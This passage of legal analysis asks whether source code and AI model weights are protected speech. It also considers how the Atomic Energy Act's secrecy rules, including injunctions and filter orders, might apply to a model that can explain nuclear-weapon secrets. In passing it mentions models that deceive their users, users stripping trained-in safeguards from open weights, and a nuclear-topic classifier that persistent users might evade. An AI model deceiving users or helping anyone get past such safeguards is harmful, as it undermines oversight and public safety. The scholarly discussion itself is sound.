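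Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), officials told him he could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code, without a licence. He would need one to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. Both versions had the same text, so the officials were presumably concerned with how easily someone could run the code.

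The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share information and ideas about programming. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Unlike Fletcher, the judges did not ask how people used the programs. They said courts should consider what code does later, when deciding whether the government has justified a restriction under intermediate scrutiny. The government had meanwhile amended its rules, so the Sixth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Junger could still challenge them as a whole.

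### Code that unlocks DVDs

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how little a speaker may gain from coverage. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs, in both source and object code. Film studios sued him under a federal law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, based its analysis on who was communicating with whom:

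- A programmer's commands to a computer are never speech in the constitutional sense.
- What a program communicates to an ordinary user is sometimes speech, depending on whether it informs the user's own judgment or merely triggers an action.
- Code that one programmer shows another is speech, even in object form, if it conveys information that a person can understand.

AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* quotes the court's reason for treating code as speech, which is that it "will often convey information capable of comprehension and assessment by a human being". Corley's program met that standard, but the court still upheld an order that stopped him from posting it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock a DVD, not the information it conveyed to a reader.

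### The gun-printing files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a 2026 commentary in a University of Richmond law journal, notes that the company and the federal government settled an earlier dispute over a licensing rule before any court finally resolved the free-speech question.

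In July 2018 the attorney general of New Jersey threatened to sue the company if it kept publishing such files for the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain "digital instructions" by any means, including the internet, to anyone in New Jersey who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The law covers design files and other code, stored as a digital model, that could be used to 3D-print a gun or a gun part. The company still publishes its files but screens out unlicensed people in New Jersey. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members want to receive the files, challenged the law.

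On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, ruled against them. Krause, who wrote for the court, agreed with the earlier decisions that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that judges may not assume it does, because all code is functional. Anyone who invokes the First Amendment must show that the particular use of code that the law burdens involves communicating ideas. The First Amendment does not cover code with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

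The court therefore rejected *Junger*'s rule and its comparison with music. Krause wrote that a musical score has no purely functional use, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She borrowed legal scholar Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger* that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to convey the idea of doing so, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. She added that if all code were speech, ordinary laws against spreading viruses and ransomware would be in doubt.

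The company also argued that its files were speech because they were information. It cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court wrote that creating and sharing information is speech. Krause answered that the Court had not needed that statement to decide the case. She found the files closer to navigational charts, which courts have treated as technical tools, like a compass. This comparison is weaker than the one with viruses, because the chart cases were about whether publishers are liable for accidents caused by faulty charts. A ban on publishing accurate charts would raise a different problem.

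Krause told courts to consider five matters in deciding whether the First Amendment covers code:

1. its technical nature, such as whether it is source or object code;
2. how people use it in context;
3. who is communicating through it, and with whom;
4. whether its purpose is to perform a function, to express an idea or both;
5. what, if anything, it communicates.

The company lost because its complaint gave the judges too little detail to apply these factors. The complaint listed file formats and named several guns, but did not say which files could program a printer. A file "concerning" the pistol might describe its history, which the New Jersey law does not restrict. For the files the law did restrict, the company said only that each had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", and that the files were "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves.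 The trial judge had invited the company to add detail to the complaint, but it chose not to.

The Third Circuit left open whether gun-printing files are speech, and it never asked whether New Jersey had justified its law. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, by a gun-control group that had supported the state, therefore overstates the ruling. A better complaint could lead to a different result. The ruling's lasting effect is that a publisher of code must now prove that the First Amendment covers the code before the state has to defend its law.

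### The petition to the Supreme Court

In August 2026 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Their lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the appeals courts disagree about when to consider what code does. The Sixth Circuit treats source code as covered by the First Amendment and considers its function later, when the government tries to justify the restriction. The Third Circuit considers function at the start, where it can prevent the First Amendment from applying at all.

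This difference could change the result of a case, because a law restricting code that the First Amendment doesn't cover needs only a rational basis. Two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal trial judge in Florida called it persuasive, adopted its five factors and refused temporary relief to another plaintiff, CTRLPew, whose complaint also lacked the necessary facts.

Blackman and Flores exaggerate the conflict by describing the other appeals courts as nearly unanimous. The Second Circuit said in *Corley* that commands to a computer are never speech, so it also excludes some code from First Amendment coverage at the outset. In the D.C. Circuit decision they cite, *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), the government had conceded that the First Amendment applied. *Junger* concerned source code, and Krause doubted that the gun files fit neatly into either category.

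They also argue that courts should never consider function when deciding whether something is speech, because courts treat even threats and incitement as speech and then ask whether the government may punish them. But courts do exclude some activities carried out in words, such as agreements to fix prices, without applying any First Amendment test. Their practical objection is more persuasive. Under the Third Circuit's rule, someone who publishes an unfamiliar kind of file may have to supply an expert's account of the technology before the case has properly begun.

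The U.S. Supreme Court's docket page for petition No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey first waived its right to respond. On September 24 the Court asked for a response anyway, which suggests that at least one justice did not want to reject the petition without hearing from the state. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25. By early December the Court had neither accepted nor refused the case. Even if it accepts, it might not address code, since the petitioners also ask whether a New Jersey court should have sent the lawsuit back to Texas.

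### What the code cases mean for weights

None of the four decisions concerned anything quite like model weights. Their rules suggest different answers for a developer who posts a file for anyone to download and run.

| Decision | What makes code speech | An ordinary weights file |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (1999, withdrawn) | Specialists use source code to exchange ideas | Probably not speech, unless the evidence shows that researchers use weights in this way |
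| *Junger* (2000) | Source code is a means of exchanging ideas about programming | Unclear, because weights are not source code but do convey information about a model |
| *Corley* (2001) | It conveys information that a person can understand | Not speech when it only directs a computer; possibly speech between experts who can learn something from it |
| *Defense Distributed* (2026) | The use that the law burdens communicates ideas | Not speech unless the developer proves an expressive purpose or use |

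*Junger* helps developers most if a court extends its reasoning beyond source code. Researchers share weights to share what they have built, and no written description conveys a model as exactly. But *Junger* also called source code the preferred way for programmers to communicate with one another, and programmers don't use weights to explain ideas to colleagues.

A developer could answer the Third Circuit with an argument that Defense Distributed did not have, which is that a language model produces text, while a gun file is used to produce a gun. In that respect, weights resemble a player piano roll, which people don't normally read but which makes a machine play music. The developer would have to convince the court to consider the model's outputs and not only the file. Whether the court should do so depends on whether the outputs are speech, and on whether the law restricts the file because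 of those outputs or because the same file can also help someone attack a computer network.

Even if the First Amendment covers model weights, courts following *Corley* would likely apply intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at dangerous capabilities, so the government would not have to show that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve its goal.

### Machine parts or compiled speech

Rozenshtein argues that distributing weights is not generally protected, because people do not use weights to express ideas to one another. Weights mainly determine how a computer responds to a given input. He compares the Python code for a tiny model, which anyone with a little training can follow, with the model's weights, a list of numbers that even an expert cannot interpret by reading. In his view, code counts as speech only where its expressive role outweighs its functional one.

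That standard is stricter than the courts' own. *Junger* and *Corley* held that the First Amendment covered plainly functional code, and even the Third Circuit excluded only "purely" functional code. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026), a University of Illinois conference paper, has the same problem. It calls weights "predominantly functional", concludes that distributing them is conduct, and attaches listeners' rights to a model's outputs instead. A developer in the Third Circuit could accept that weights are predominantly functional and still claim coverage for any remaining expressive use. The paper also cites security research that treats weights as valuable assets that thieves might steal. That is a good reason to guard them, but it has little bearing on whether the First Amendment covers them, since an unpublished novel can also be valuable and worth stealing.

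Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield made a related argument in Lawfare's 2024 defence of the California safety bill. They wrote that no human writes weights or can read them, so weights do not carry a particular message that an audience would understand. *Hurley*, the parade case, weakens the demand for a particular message. The claim that no human can read weights also depends on the state of the science. The three noted that leading experts had needed months and large computing resources just to begin to interpret a medium-sized model. If better tools let researchers read more of what a model has learned, the *Corley* test will become easier to meet.

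The stronger argument is that safety laws restrict weights because of what the weights do. This argument supports intermediate scrutiny even if weights are partly expressive, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether weights are speech.

*Lawfare* also published the opposite view. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, objects to treating weights as instructions at all. The software that runs a model consists of instructions, or algorithms, and he would let the government regulate it under intermediate scrutiny. Weights are the data on which that software operates. His argument for protecting them runs as follows:

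1. Developers train a language model on an enormous collection of human speech.
2. People choose and weight that material so that the model represents the world in the way they want, which is an editorial judgment.
3. The resulting weights encode both the speech and the judgment.
4. A law on the size, design or distribution of a language model therefore restricts pure speech, and must survive strict scrutiny.

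Paradis replies to Rozenshtein that nearly all electronic speech is unreadable in raw form. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc, but a ban on selling a recording would still restrict music. He limits the argument to language models and assumes that a protein-folding model deserves only whatever protection scientific data has.

Paradis is right that being unreadable in raw form does not settle whether model weights are speech. But his comparison to a music disc fails, because a disc player recovers the work a musician recorded, while a language model generates new text that nobody composed. He concedes that models compress their material far more and do not convey discrete ideas as a sentence does, but he sees no reason in existing law why that should matter. One reason it should is that his argument would also cover email spam filters, which people build by selecting and weighting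 a large collection of messages. Few judges would apply strict scrutiny to a rule about spam filters. Developers also train today's models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, such as writing programs that work, which is hard to describe as compiling anyone's speech.

His last step has a separate problem, because strict scrutiny applies mainly to rules based on content, not to every rule about speech. He compares limits on a model's size to limits on the resolution of an image or the tone of a piece of music. But the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny when New York controlled the sound at its Central Park bandshell, even though music is plainly speech. A licence requirement triggered by the amount of computing power used in training would be content-neutral in much the same way. Strict scrutiny would be more likely if officials could refuse a licence because of the content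 of the model's answers.

### Users who need the file

Rozenshtein makes an exception for limits on weights that stop people from using a model. He writes that the government could not ban a video game, even though the game's object code may not be speech. He thinks the exception matters little because most people use models that run on a company's servers, so they do not need the weights.

His answer works for a law that restricts only downloads. It fails if officials can also block access through a company's servers, as they could under the scheme that Mark and Scher describe. Some users may also want their own copy of a model so that they can keep their questions private, change how it behaves, or go on using it after the company withdraws it. The Abundance Institute, a policy group, told the government in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that open models offer particular advantages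 to non-profits like itself and that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict publishing and using them. Whether a court should weigh these interests heavily depends on what remains available. A user who has lost one powerful model but can download dozens of others has lost less than the reader in *Lamont*, who had no substitute for the *Peking Review*.

### Training code, a political model and research access

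Training code has a stronger claim to count as speech than any other part of an AI system. People write it, discuss it and teach it in graduate courses, so Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it even though they would leave weights unprotected. A researcher who publishes a training script with a paper would probably be covered by the First Amendment under all four decisions. The claim is much weaker when a company keeps the same script private and runs it on its own computers, because the company is then only giving commands to a machine. A law that required a licence to train a large model would restrict running the script but could leave everyone free to publish it.

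Suppose instead that an activist fine-tunes an open-weight model, meaning trains it further, so that it argues for abolishing the income tax. Paradis gives a similar example, in which a model trained only on Fox News transcripts gives starkly different results from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. The activist chose the message and wants people to receive it, so under the Third Circuit's factors the activist could point to an expressive purpose, a human audience and an identifiable idea. That is probably enough for First Amendment coverage, even though nobody can find the idea by reading the weights.

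First Amendment coverage would not necessarily defeat a licensing rule. The government could say that it restricts the model because of abilities it had before the activist fine-tuned it. The activist's changes can sometimes be separated from the original model, since a developer can often publish a fine-tune as a small file of adjustments that works only with the original weights. A law that controlled dangerous original weights but left such files alone would restrict less of the activist's speech. If officials licensed the fine-tunes they liked and refused the others, the activist would have a strong claim under almost any theory.

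Rozenshtein allows for another kind of political act, in which someone posts weights mainly to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply to the posting. But he thinks the government would win if its interest was important and unrelated to the protest, and if it restricted no more speech than necessary.

A researcher who wants to study a model's weights has a different kind of claim. Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights are scientific data, like the output of a seismograph, and answers that people mainly use them to run models. That is true of the public, but not of a scientist who examines how a model stores facts or why it deceives its users. The Third Circuit looks at the particular use that a law burdens, which here is research. Fletcher also treated source code's role in peer review as important. Scientists who cannot obtain a model's weights may be unable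 to check what others report about its internal workings.

Kerr's criticism of *Junger* still applies. He observed that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand one over and let the other person take it apart, but this does not make the padlock speech. Similarly, a scientist's need to examine an object does not always create a right to obtain it. The scientist's claim is more persuasive when the weights are evidence in a published dispute, and when a colleague is willing to share them and only the government prevents it. A law that let qualified researchers study restricted weights under secure conditions would remove much of the burden, though officials would still decide who qualifies.

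## The disclosure ban applied to an AI model

Suppose Energy Department officials test a new general-purpose AI model and conclude that, with the right prompts, it will explain a part of weapon design that the government still keeps secret. The developer trained the model on public text and has never seen a government file. It sells access to the model online and plans to publish the weights next week. The Attorney General asks a judge for two injunctions under the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. § 2280), one to stop the company from offering the model on its servers and the other to stop it from publishing the weights.

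Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton University blog post, argue that the Act probably reaches such a model. To win, the government would need four premises:

1. The model's answer is Restricted Data, although the model built it from public sources.
2. The company communicates the data when the model answers a user, or when the company publishes the weights.
3. The company has reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.
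4. The Constitution allows a court to stop the disclosure in advance.

Zhang and Henderson defend the first three premises and say little about the fourth.

### Whether the answer is Restricted Data

In United States v. The Progressive, the only court case to test the ban, the judge accepted that an author can create a secret by combining published facts. Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" that a court would treat a model's synthesis the same way. The Act's text supports them because it covers "all data" on the listed subjects, with no exception for data that a machine produces.

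A magazine article is a fixed text, however, and officials could mark the passages they objected to. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and some of its answers will be wrong. The government would have to show that the model gives the correct explanation often enough to be useful, which means telling the judge, in sealed papers, which explanation is correct. The company's engineers might have no right to read those papers, even though they would have to change the model.

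Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a model that never had access to nuclear secrets has none to reveal. Her argument is persuasive about recitation, because a model can't repeat a document it wasn't trained on, but weaker about inference. Howard Morland had no access to secret documents either, and today's models can reach conclusions that appear nowhere in their training data. It is not publicly known whether any model can do this reliably in weapons physics.

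The department's procedures could also slow the case down. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify privately generated information, and they have seldom done so. Secrecy News reports that the department's classification director recalled at least one case besides the 2001 decision on a laser process, and it too involved separating isotopes with lasers. An older text of the Department of Energy's *10 C.F.R. Subpart B* gives headquarters 90 days to decide on information that an authorised holder thinks may be Restricted Data. The hypothetical company plans to publish in a week, so officials would have to move much faster.

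### Whether the weights are secret

Zhang and Henderson also suggest that the weights themselves might be born secret. If the public can retrieve nuclear information from a model, they argue, some or all of its weights may be secret from the moment that training encoded the information in them. If the company can keep the model from revealing the information, only the outputs might be secret. They therefore treat open-weight models, which are extremely hard to filter, differently from models that stay on a company's servers.

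This distinction fits the Act poorly. Whether data is Restricted Data depends on its subject, not on how well anyone guards it, so if the weights contain Restricted Data, they still contain it when stored on a secure server. A filter only affects whether the company discloses the data, which is a separate element of the offence.

An older version of the Department of Energy's regulations, *10 C.F.R. Part 1045*, defines information as the facts or knowledge itself, "as opposed to the medium in which it is contained". It defines a document as a medium that records information, or a product that "contains or reveals" it. Under these definitions, a weights file is not itself Restricted Data, but it could be a document that reveals Restricted Data.

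That gives the developer limited help, because Section 2274 forbids a person to communicate information and also any document, plan, "model, instrument, appliance" or similar thing "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". (In 1954 a "model" meant a physical replica.) The government could therefore argue that the weights incorporate Restricted Data, without claiming that the weights themselves are born secret.

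The harder question is whether a model that can work out a secret already incorporates it. A model that memorised a leaked passage during training and will recite it fairly clearly does. The answer is less clear if the model learned general physics and derives the secret step by step when a user asks. A physicist who could solve the same problem doesn't carry Restricted Data in her head before she solves it, but a rule that treated the ability to find a secret as possession of it would cover her as well. Zhang and Henderson's account of information "embedded" in weights works for the memorised passage, but they leave the other case open, asking at what point an AI system doing its own research produces something "born classified".

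Officials have faced a similar choice with scientific software. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) describes how the government classified all American research on one kind of laboratory fusion in the 1960s and had declassified nearly all of it by the mid-1990s. After that, the secrecy of a computer code depended on whether it applied directly to weapons or was calibrated with weapons data, not on the physics it modelled. By analogy, a language model fine-tuned on weapons test results would be secret, but a general model trained on a great deal of physics would not. These past decisions show how officials have used their discretion, but they don't limit what the statute lets officials claim.

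### Who communicates the answer

A model cannot violate the Act, because it is not a person. A user who asks it a question only receives information, which is a crime only with the harmful intent that section 2275 requires. A user who passes the answer on may be communicating the information under the Act.

The obvious defendant is the company that developed the model. Its servers send the text to a customer, and the words "communicates, transmits, or discloses" don't require that an employee read the text first. The company could compare itself to a telephone network, but a network only transmits what callers say, while the company built and runs the system that wrote the answer. The comparison is more useful on the company's state of mind, since employees who have never seen an answer can hardly have a view about what its reader will do with it.

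When a company publishes a model's weights, people can get the information only by running the model and asking the right question. If a few ordinary prompts are enough, a court would probably treat the publication as a disclosure. If an expert needs several weeks of prompting or further training the model, the expert has done much of the work of obtaining the information, and it is harder to say that the company disclosed it.

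### What the company had reason to believe

Zhang and Henderson give two reasons why the mental element might be easy to prove. The judge in 1979 seemed to infer the magazine's state of mind from the danger of the article, and AI companies publish warnings about their own products. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that frontier models were "substantially closer" to posing real cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

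AI companies have published such warnings. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes tests of whether the model could help people who wanted to develop nuclear and other weapons. In some cases it shortened their research by several hours. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model's capabilities and safeguards. It says the company gives the model the same protections as models it "conservatively" treats as able to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

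These statements prove less than a prosecutor would want. They describe what a model might help someone do, whereas section 2274(b) requires reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" in a harmful way. They also concern broad categories of risk, and the Mythos card's summary of findings has headings for chemical and biological risks and for autonomy, but none for nuclear weapons. A company that takes precautions because it cannot rule out a danger has not admitted that the danger is real, let alone that it knows of a particular secret.

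The Supreme Court gave similar wording a narrow meaning in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), in which a Soviet agent had bought naval intelligence reports. The Espionage Act required intent or reason to believe that the information would be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. The Court said this required the defendant to have acted in "bad faith". A company that tests its model, reports the results and installs safeguards could cite that phrase to argue that it acted in good faith.

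The government has an argument about scale that it did not have in 1979. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users almost certainly has some who work for hostile governments, so a company that lets everyone ask about weapons might have reason to believe one of those users will use the answer. The Supreme Court was wary of similar reasoning in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil suit by relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack. It held unanimously that social media companies had not aided the attack merely because they knew terrorists were among their users. That case concerned a different statute and mental element, but the same caution would apply here.

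Once officials explain which answer worries them, the company can no longer claim that it didn't know about the secret, but the government must still prove that the company had reason to believe someone would misuse it. If the company keeps giving the public the same answer after the briefing, a judge would find it easier to infer bad faith.

Using safety tests as evidence would also give companies a reason not to run them. A jury weighing a "reason to believe" charge can consider what a sensible company would have noticed, so ignorance is not a complete defence, but prosecutors would find the charge easier to prove if a test had produced a written warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related problem in chemical and biological research, where people who study whether AI helps with weapons may inadvertently break national security laws or treaties. They therefore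 often test models on harmless substitute tasks.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, testers face legal risk mainly when they publish their results. An engineer who gets secret information out of a model doesn't commit the crime of receipt if they have no intent to harm the country or help a foreign one. Sharing the information with a colleague who will fix the model isn't a crime either, unless the engineer has reason to expect misuse.

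### An order against the online service

If the first three premises hold, the company will argue that the order is an unconstitutional prior restraint. If users have a right to receive the answers, Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case requires the government to show that disclosure will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

That is as difficult as it was in 1979, because a reader would still need a weapons programme, materials and industry. Mark and Scher note that the science behind the first atomic bomb was public and that building one took infrastructure only the government could supply. A model can help a reader more than an article can, because it answers follow-up questions and corrects mistakes, but it doesn't supply the materials or the industry.

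The government's best evidence would be company records showing that a customer connected to a foreign weapons programme had asked the relevant questions and received correct answers. The harm would then be much more direct, but the obvious remedy would be to close that customer's account rather than cut off everyone else.

A shutdown would also stop the model from writing poems and explaining tax forms. In *Near v. Minnesota*, the state could not shut down a newspaper for publishing some defamatory issues. A judge asked to shut down a general-purpose service over its answers on one subject would face a similar objection, even if the First Amendment did not protect those answers. The three factors from *Nebraska Press* also weigh against a shutdown, because the company can instead filter its answers, identify its customers and limit what they may ask.

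### When other models give the same answer

Under *Nebraska Press*, a judge must ask whether an order would achieve its purpose. If several other models give the same explanation, and anyone can download some of them from foreign websites, an injunction against one American company would protect very little.

Developers already reason this way about their own releases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that Beam adds an "immaterial" amount to biological-weapons capability compared with open-weight models. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to chemical weapons, Beam scored 62.4 per cent, against 78.2 per cent for another model, GLM-5.3. The report cautions that such scores don't directly establish a difference in the ability to cause harm. Two models with similar scores on general questions can also differ on the one answer that worries officials, so a court would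 need to compare the models on that answer.

Only people with security clearances could safely make the comparison. The company's best defence is that the information is already public, but it may not be allowed to know what that information is. A judge could appoint a cleared expert to test the other models. Since the government has to justify a prior restraint, the court should resolve any doubt about the result in the company's favour.

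The government can make three replies:

- It can repeat the holding in *The Progressive* that information stays secret until the government officially discloses it. That describes the information's status under the Act, but it does not show that an order would prevent any harm.
- It can argue that if every developer may point to the others, no court can ever stop any of them. This is a fair complaint, but it is better addressed to Congress. A judge decides whether one order against one company will work.
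- It can argue that another model adds confirmation. A reader who gets the same answer from several models has more reason to trust it. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may share the same mistakes, and each additional model confirms less than an independent expert would.

The first company to offer a model with a dangerous ability cannot use this defence, so the government would have its best chance of winning an injunction against the developer of the most capable model, but only until competitors caught up.

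### An order against publishing the weights

The government has a better case against the planned release. Zhang and Henderson stress that nobody can recall published weights, so the damage would be irreparable, while the damage from an answer sent by a company's server might not be. A fixed release date also makes it easy to show that the company is "about to" commit a violation, as section 2280 requires.

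Stewart's standard also requires the harm to be certain and direct, which the permanence of a disclosure doesn't establish. The government would need evidence that the model reliably gives the secret answer, that no other available model does, and that someone able to use the answer is likely to do so.

The developer could lose the benefit of Stewart's formula if a court decides that the First Amendment doesn't cover a weights file, or if it applies only intermediate scrutiny. The developer would answer that the Act restricts data because of its subject, and that the government objects to this file because of the information in the model's outputs. This argument is stronger here than it would be against a rule on cyberattacks, because nuclear information can help only someone who understands it.

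### Filters instead of a ban

A judge who refused to shut down the online service might still order the company to block the dangerous answers. Whether such an order would work is partly a technical question. The best public evidence comes from a joint project of Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA specialists began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it would give out dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top secret environment. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings because of the nature of the work.

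In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as worrying or harmless. The NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs, written so that staff could use it without seeing more sensitive material. Anthropic built the classifier from this list and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, so that the company did not have to show the government its users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent.

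All the errors were missed weapons prompts, so these figures imply that roughly 73 per cent of the test prompts were about weapons. In real traffic, by contrast, nearly everyone who mentions nuclear subjects is a student, a patient or someone following the news. If the test used 400 prompts, only about 108 were harmless. The classifier flagged none of them, but its true false alarm rate could still be almost 3 per cent. In actual use, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. Another system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

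A court could not simply order Anthropic to use this classifier as it is. Anthropic described it as an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic, whereas an injunction would require a filter that blocks an answer before the user reads it. The classifier also missed about one weapons prompt in 19, so a persistent user might get past it. If the order demanded perfect results, the company could comply only by shutting down the service. A sensible order would require a filter that meets a stated standard and is tested regularly.

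A filter order is a prior restraint, and a judge who applied Stewart's words strictly would have to refuse it for the same reasons as a shutdown order. But it restricts far less speech, and a judge who considered both the size of a harm and its probability, as Learned Hand did, could accept it on weaker evidence than a shutdown order would need. Federal rules require every injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, and the NNSA's list suggests that officials can do this without giving away the secret.

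The company could object that the government may not dictate how it designs its model. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) makes a related argument about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude. Özden argues that Anthropic would have had to create new models to assist with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that forcing it to create them would compel expression because it trains Claude on a written statement of values. The argument draws on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding sites whose message she rejected.

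That argument is weak against an order to filter the model's answers. The company would only have to withhold certain answers, and it could tell users that a court had ordered it to. An order to retrain the model would be closer to the designer's case, but a developer that already trains its model to refuse weapons questions would struggle to argue that the government was imposing a message that was not its own.

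An order to "filter" an open-weight model would in practice forbid its release, unless the developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data and build a new version. The classifier runs on the company's servers and is not part of the published weights, and users can often remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

### A prosecution after the disclosure

The government could also wait and bring charges under section 2274(b), in which case the presumption against prior restraints would not apply. The company would argue that the section punishes speech because of its subject and must survive strict scrutiny. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is plainly a compelling interest, so the argument would be about narrow tailoring, especially whether the government may punish a company for repeating information already available from other models and published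 books.

Prosecutors would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a federal statute that makes it a crime to give foreign terrorist organisations "material support", including training and expert advice. The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated group, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court accepted that the statute restricted them because of what they wanted to say, and applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny without calling it strict scrutiny. But the majority deferred to the government's judgment that even peaceful help can strengthen a violent group, and did not require proof that these lessons would lead to an attack.

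The decision helps the government because it allows punishment for teaching a specific skill even when the teacher wishes no harm, and because it requires courts to respect official predictions about national security. But the majority stressed that the statute covered only support that people gave to, or coordinated with, groups they knew about, and that anyone could still speak and write independently. A company that answers anonymous members of the public is more like an independent publisher, unless it knows that a customer works for a foreign weapons programme.

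Cases about criminal instructions show where courts and Congress have drawn the line when a publisher doesn't know who its readers are. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states let the suit go ahead. The publisher had conceded, for purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals and knew they would use the book. The court also thought a jury could infer this intent from the book's contents and marketing. It warned that the First Amendment might bar liability where a publisher merely foresaw or knew that someone could misuse its information. The case settled in 1999 before trial.

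In April 1997 the Justice Department had reached a similar conclusion in a report on bomb-making instructions that Congress had ordered. It found that the instructions were easy to get from libraries, bookshops and the internet. It advised that Congress could punish people who spread them intending to help with crimes, or who gave them to a particular person they knew was planning one. It also advised that the government generally could not punish someone for publishing accurate, lawfully obtained information merely because an unknown reader might misuse it.

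Congress followed this advice in 1999 when it passed 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which also covers weapons of mass destruction. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, twice that under section 2274(b), but prosecutors must prove a more culpable state of mind.

| Law or case | What the speaker must intend or know | A company answering an unknown user |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, section 2274(b) | Reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Depends on how broadly a court reads "reason to believe" |
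| Material support statute, in *Holder* | That the recipient is a designated group or engages in terrorism | Not liable |
| *Rice v. Paladin* | Intent to help criminals | Probably not liable if it trains the model to refuse |
| Section 842(p), distribution to anyone | Intent that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence | Not liable without that intent |
| Section 842(p), teaching a particular person | That this person intends such a crime | Possibly liable if staff learn of a user's plan and let the model go on helping |

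The last row leaves a gap when no employee reads a user's conversation with a chatbot. Even if the user says exactly what they plan to do, it is doubtful that the company "knows" it, because courts usually attribute employees' knowledge to a company, and a model is not an employee.

The comparison doesn't show that section 2274(b) is unconstitutional. The Justice Department was writing about information that is lawfully public, and Congress may have more power over facts that the government has kept secret. But the born-secret reading matters most when a model works from public sources, and the distinction is weakest there because the model's information didn't come from the government.

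A company would begin a vagueness challenge by arguing that it cannot easily find out what the law forbids. The classification guides that list the remaining secrets are often secret themselves, and an official cannot confirm that a model's answer is correct without revealing something. The government would respond that the mental element protects people who make honest mistakes, as the Supreme Court held about the Espionage Act in *Gorin*. That response commits prosecutors to a narrow reading of "reason to believe". If they interpreted the phrase loosely enough to catch a company that published general warnings, it would give less protection and the vagueness challenge would be stronger. A company that ignored a specific official warning would have trouble making the challenge at all, because under *Holder*, people whose own conduct the law clearly covers cannot argue that it is vague for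 others.

Overbreadth is the claim that a law punishes so much protected speech that no court should enforce it against anyone. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court said that the law's unconstitutional applications must be realistic and substantially disproportionate to its lawful ones. The government can clearly apply Section 2274(b) lawfully to people who sell weapon designs to foreign governments. The section's effect on teachers, journalists and AI developers is real but hard to measure, because prosecutors have rarely tested the section. The company would do better to argue that the section is unconstitutional as applied to its own model.

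### What officials have done so far

The Energy Department does not appear to have said publicly whether the Act covers what a commercial AI model produces. In the preamble to its current classification rule, the department asserts that the Act gives it authority over Restricted Data throughout the government, but its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets principles for the department's own use of AI. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary system of classified tests for frontier models, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the system as a framework for assessing cyber capabilities, not nuclear ones.

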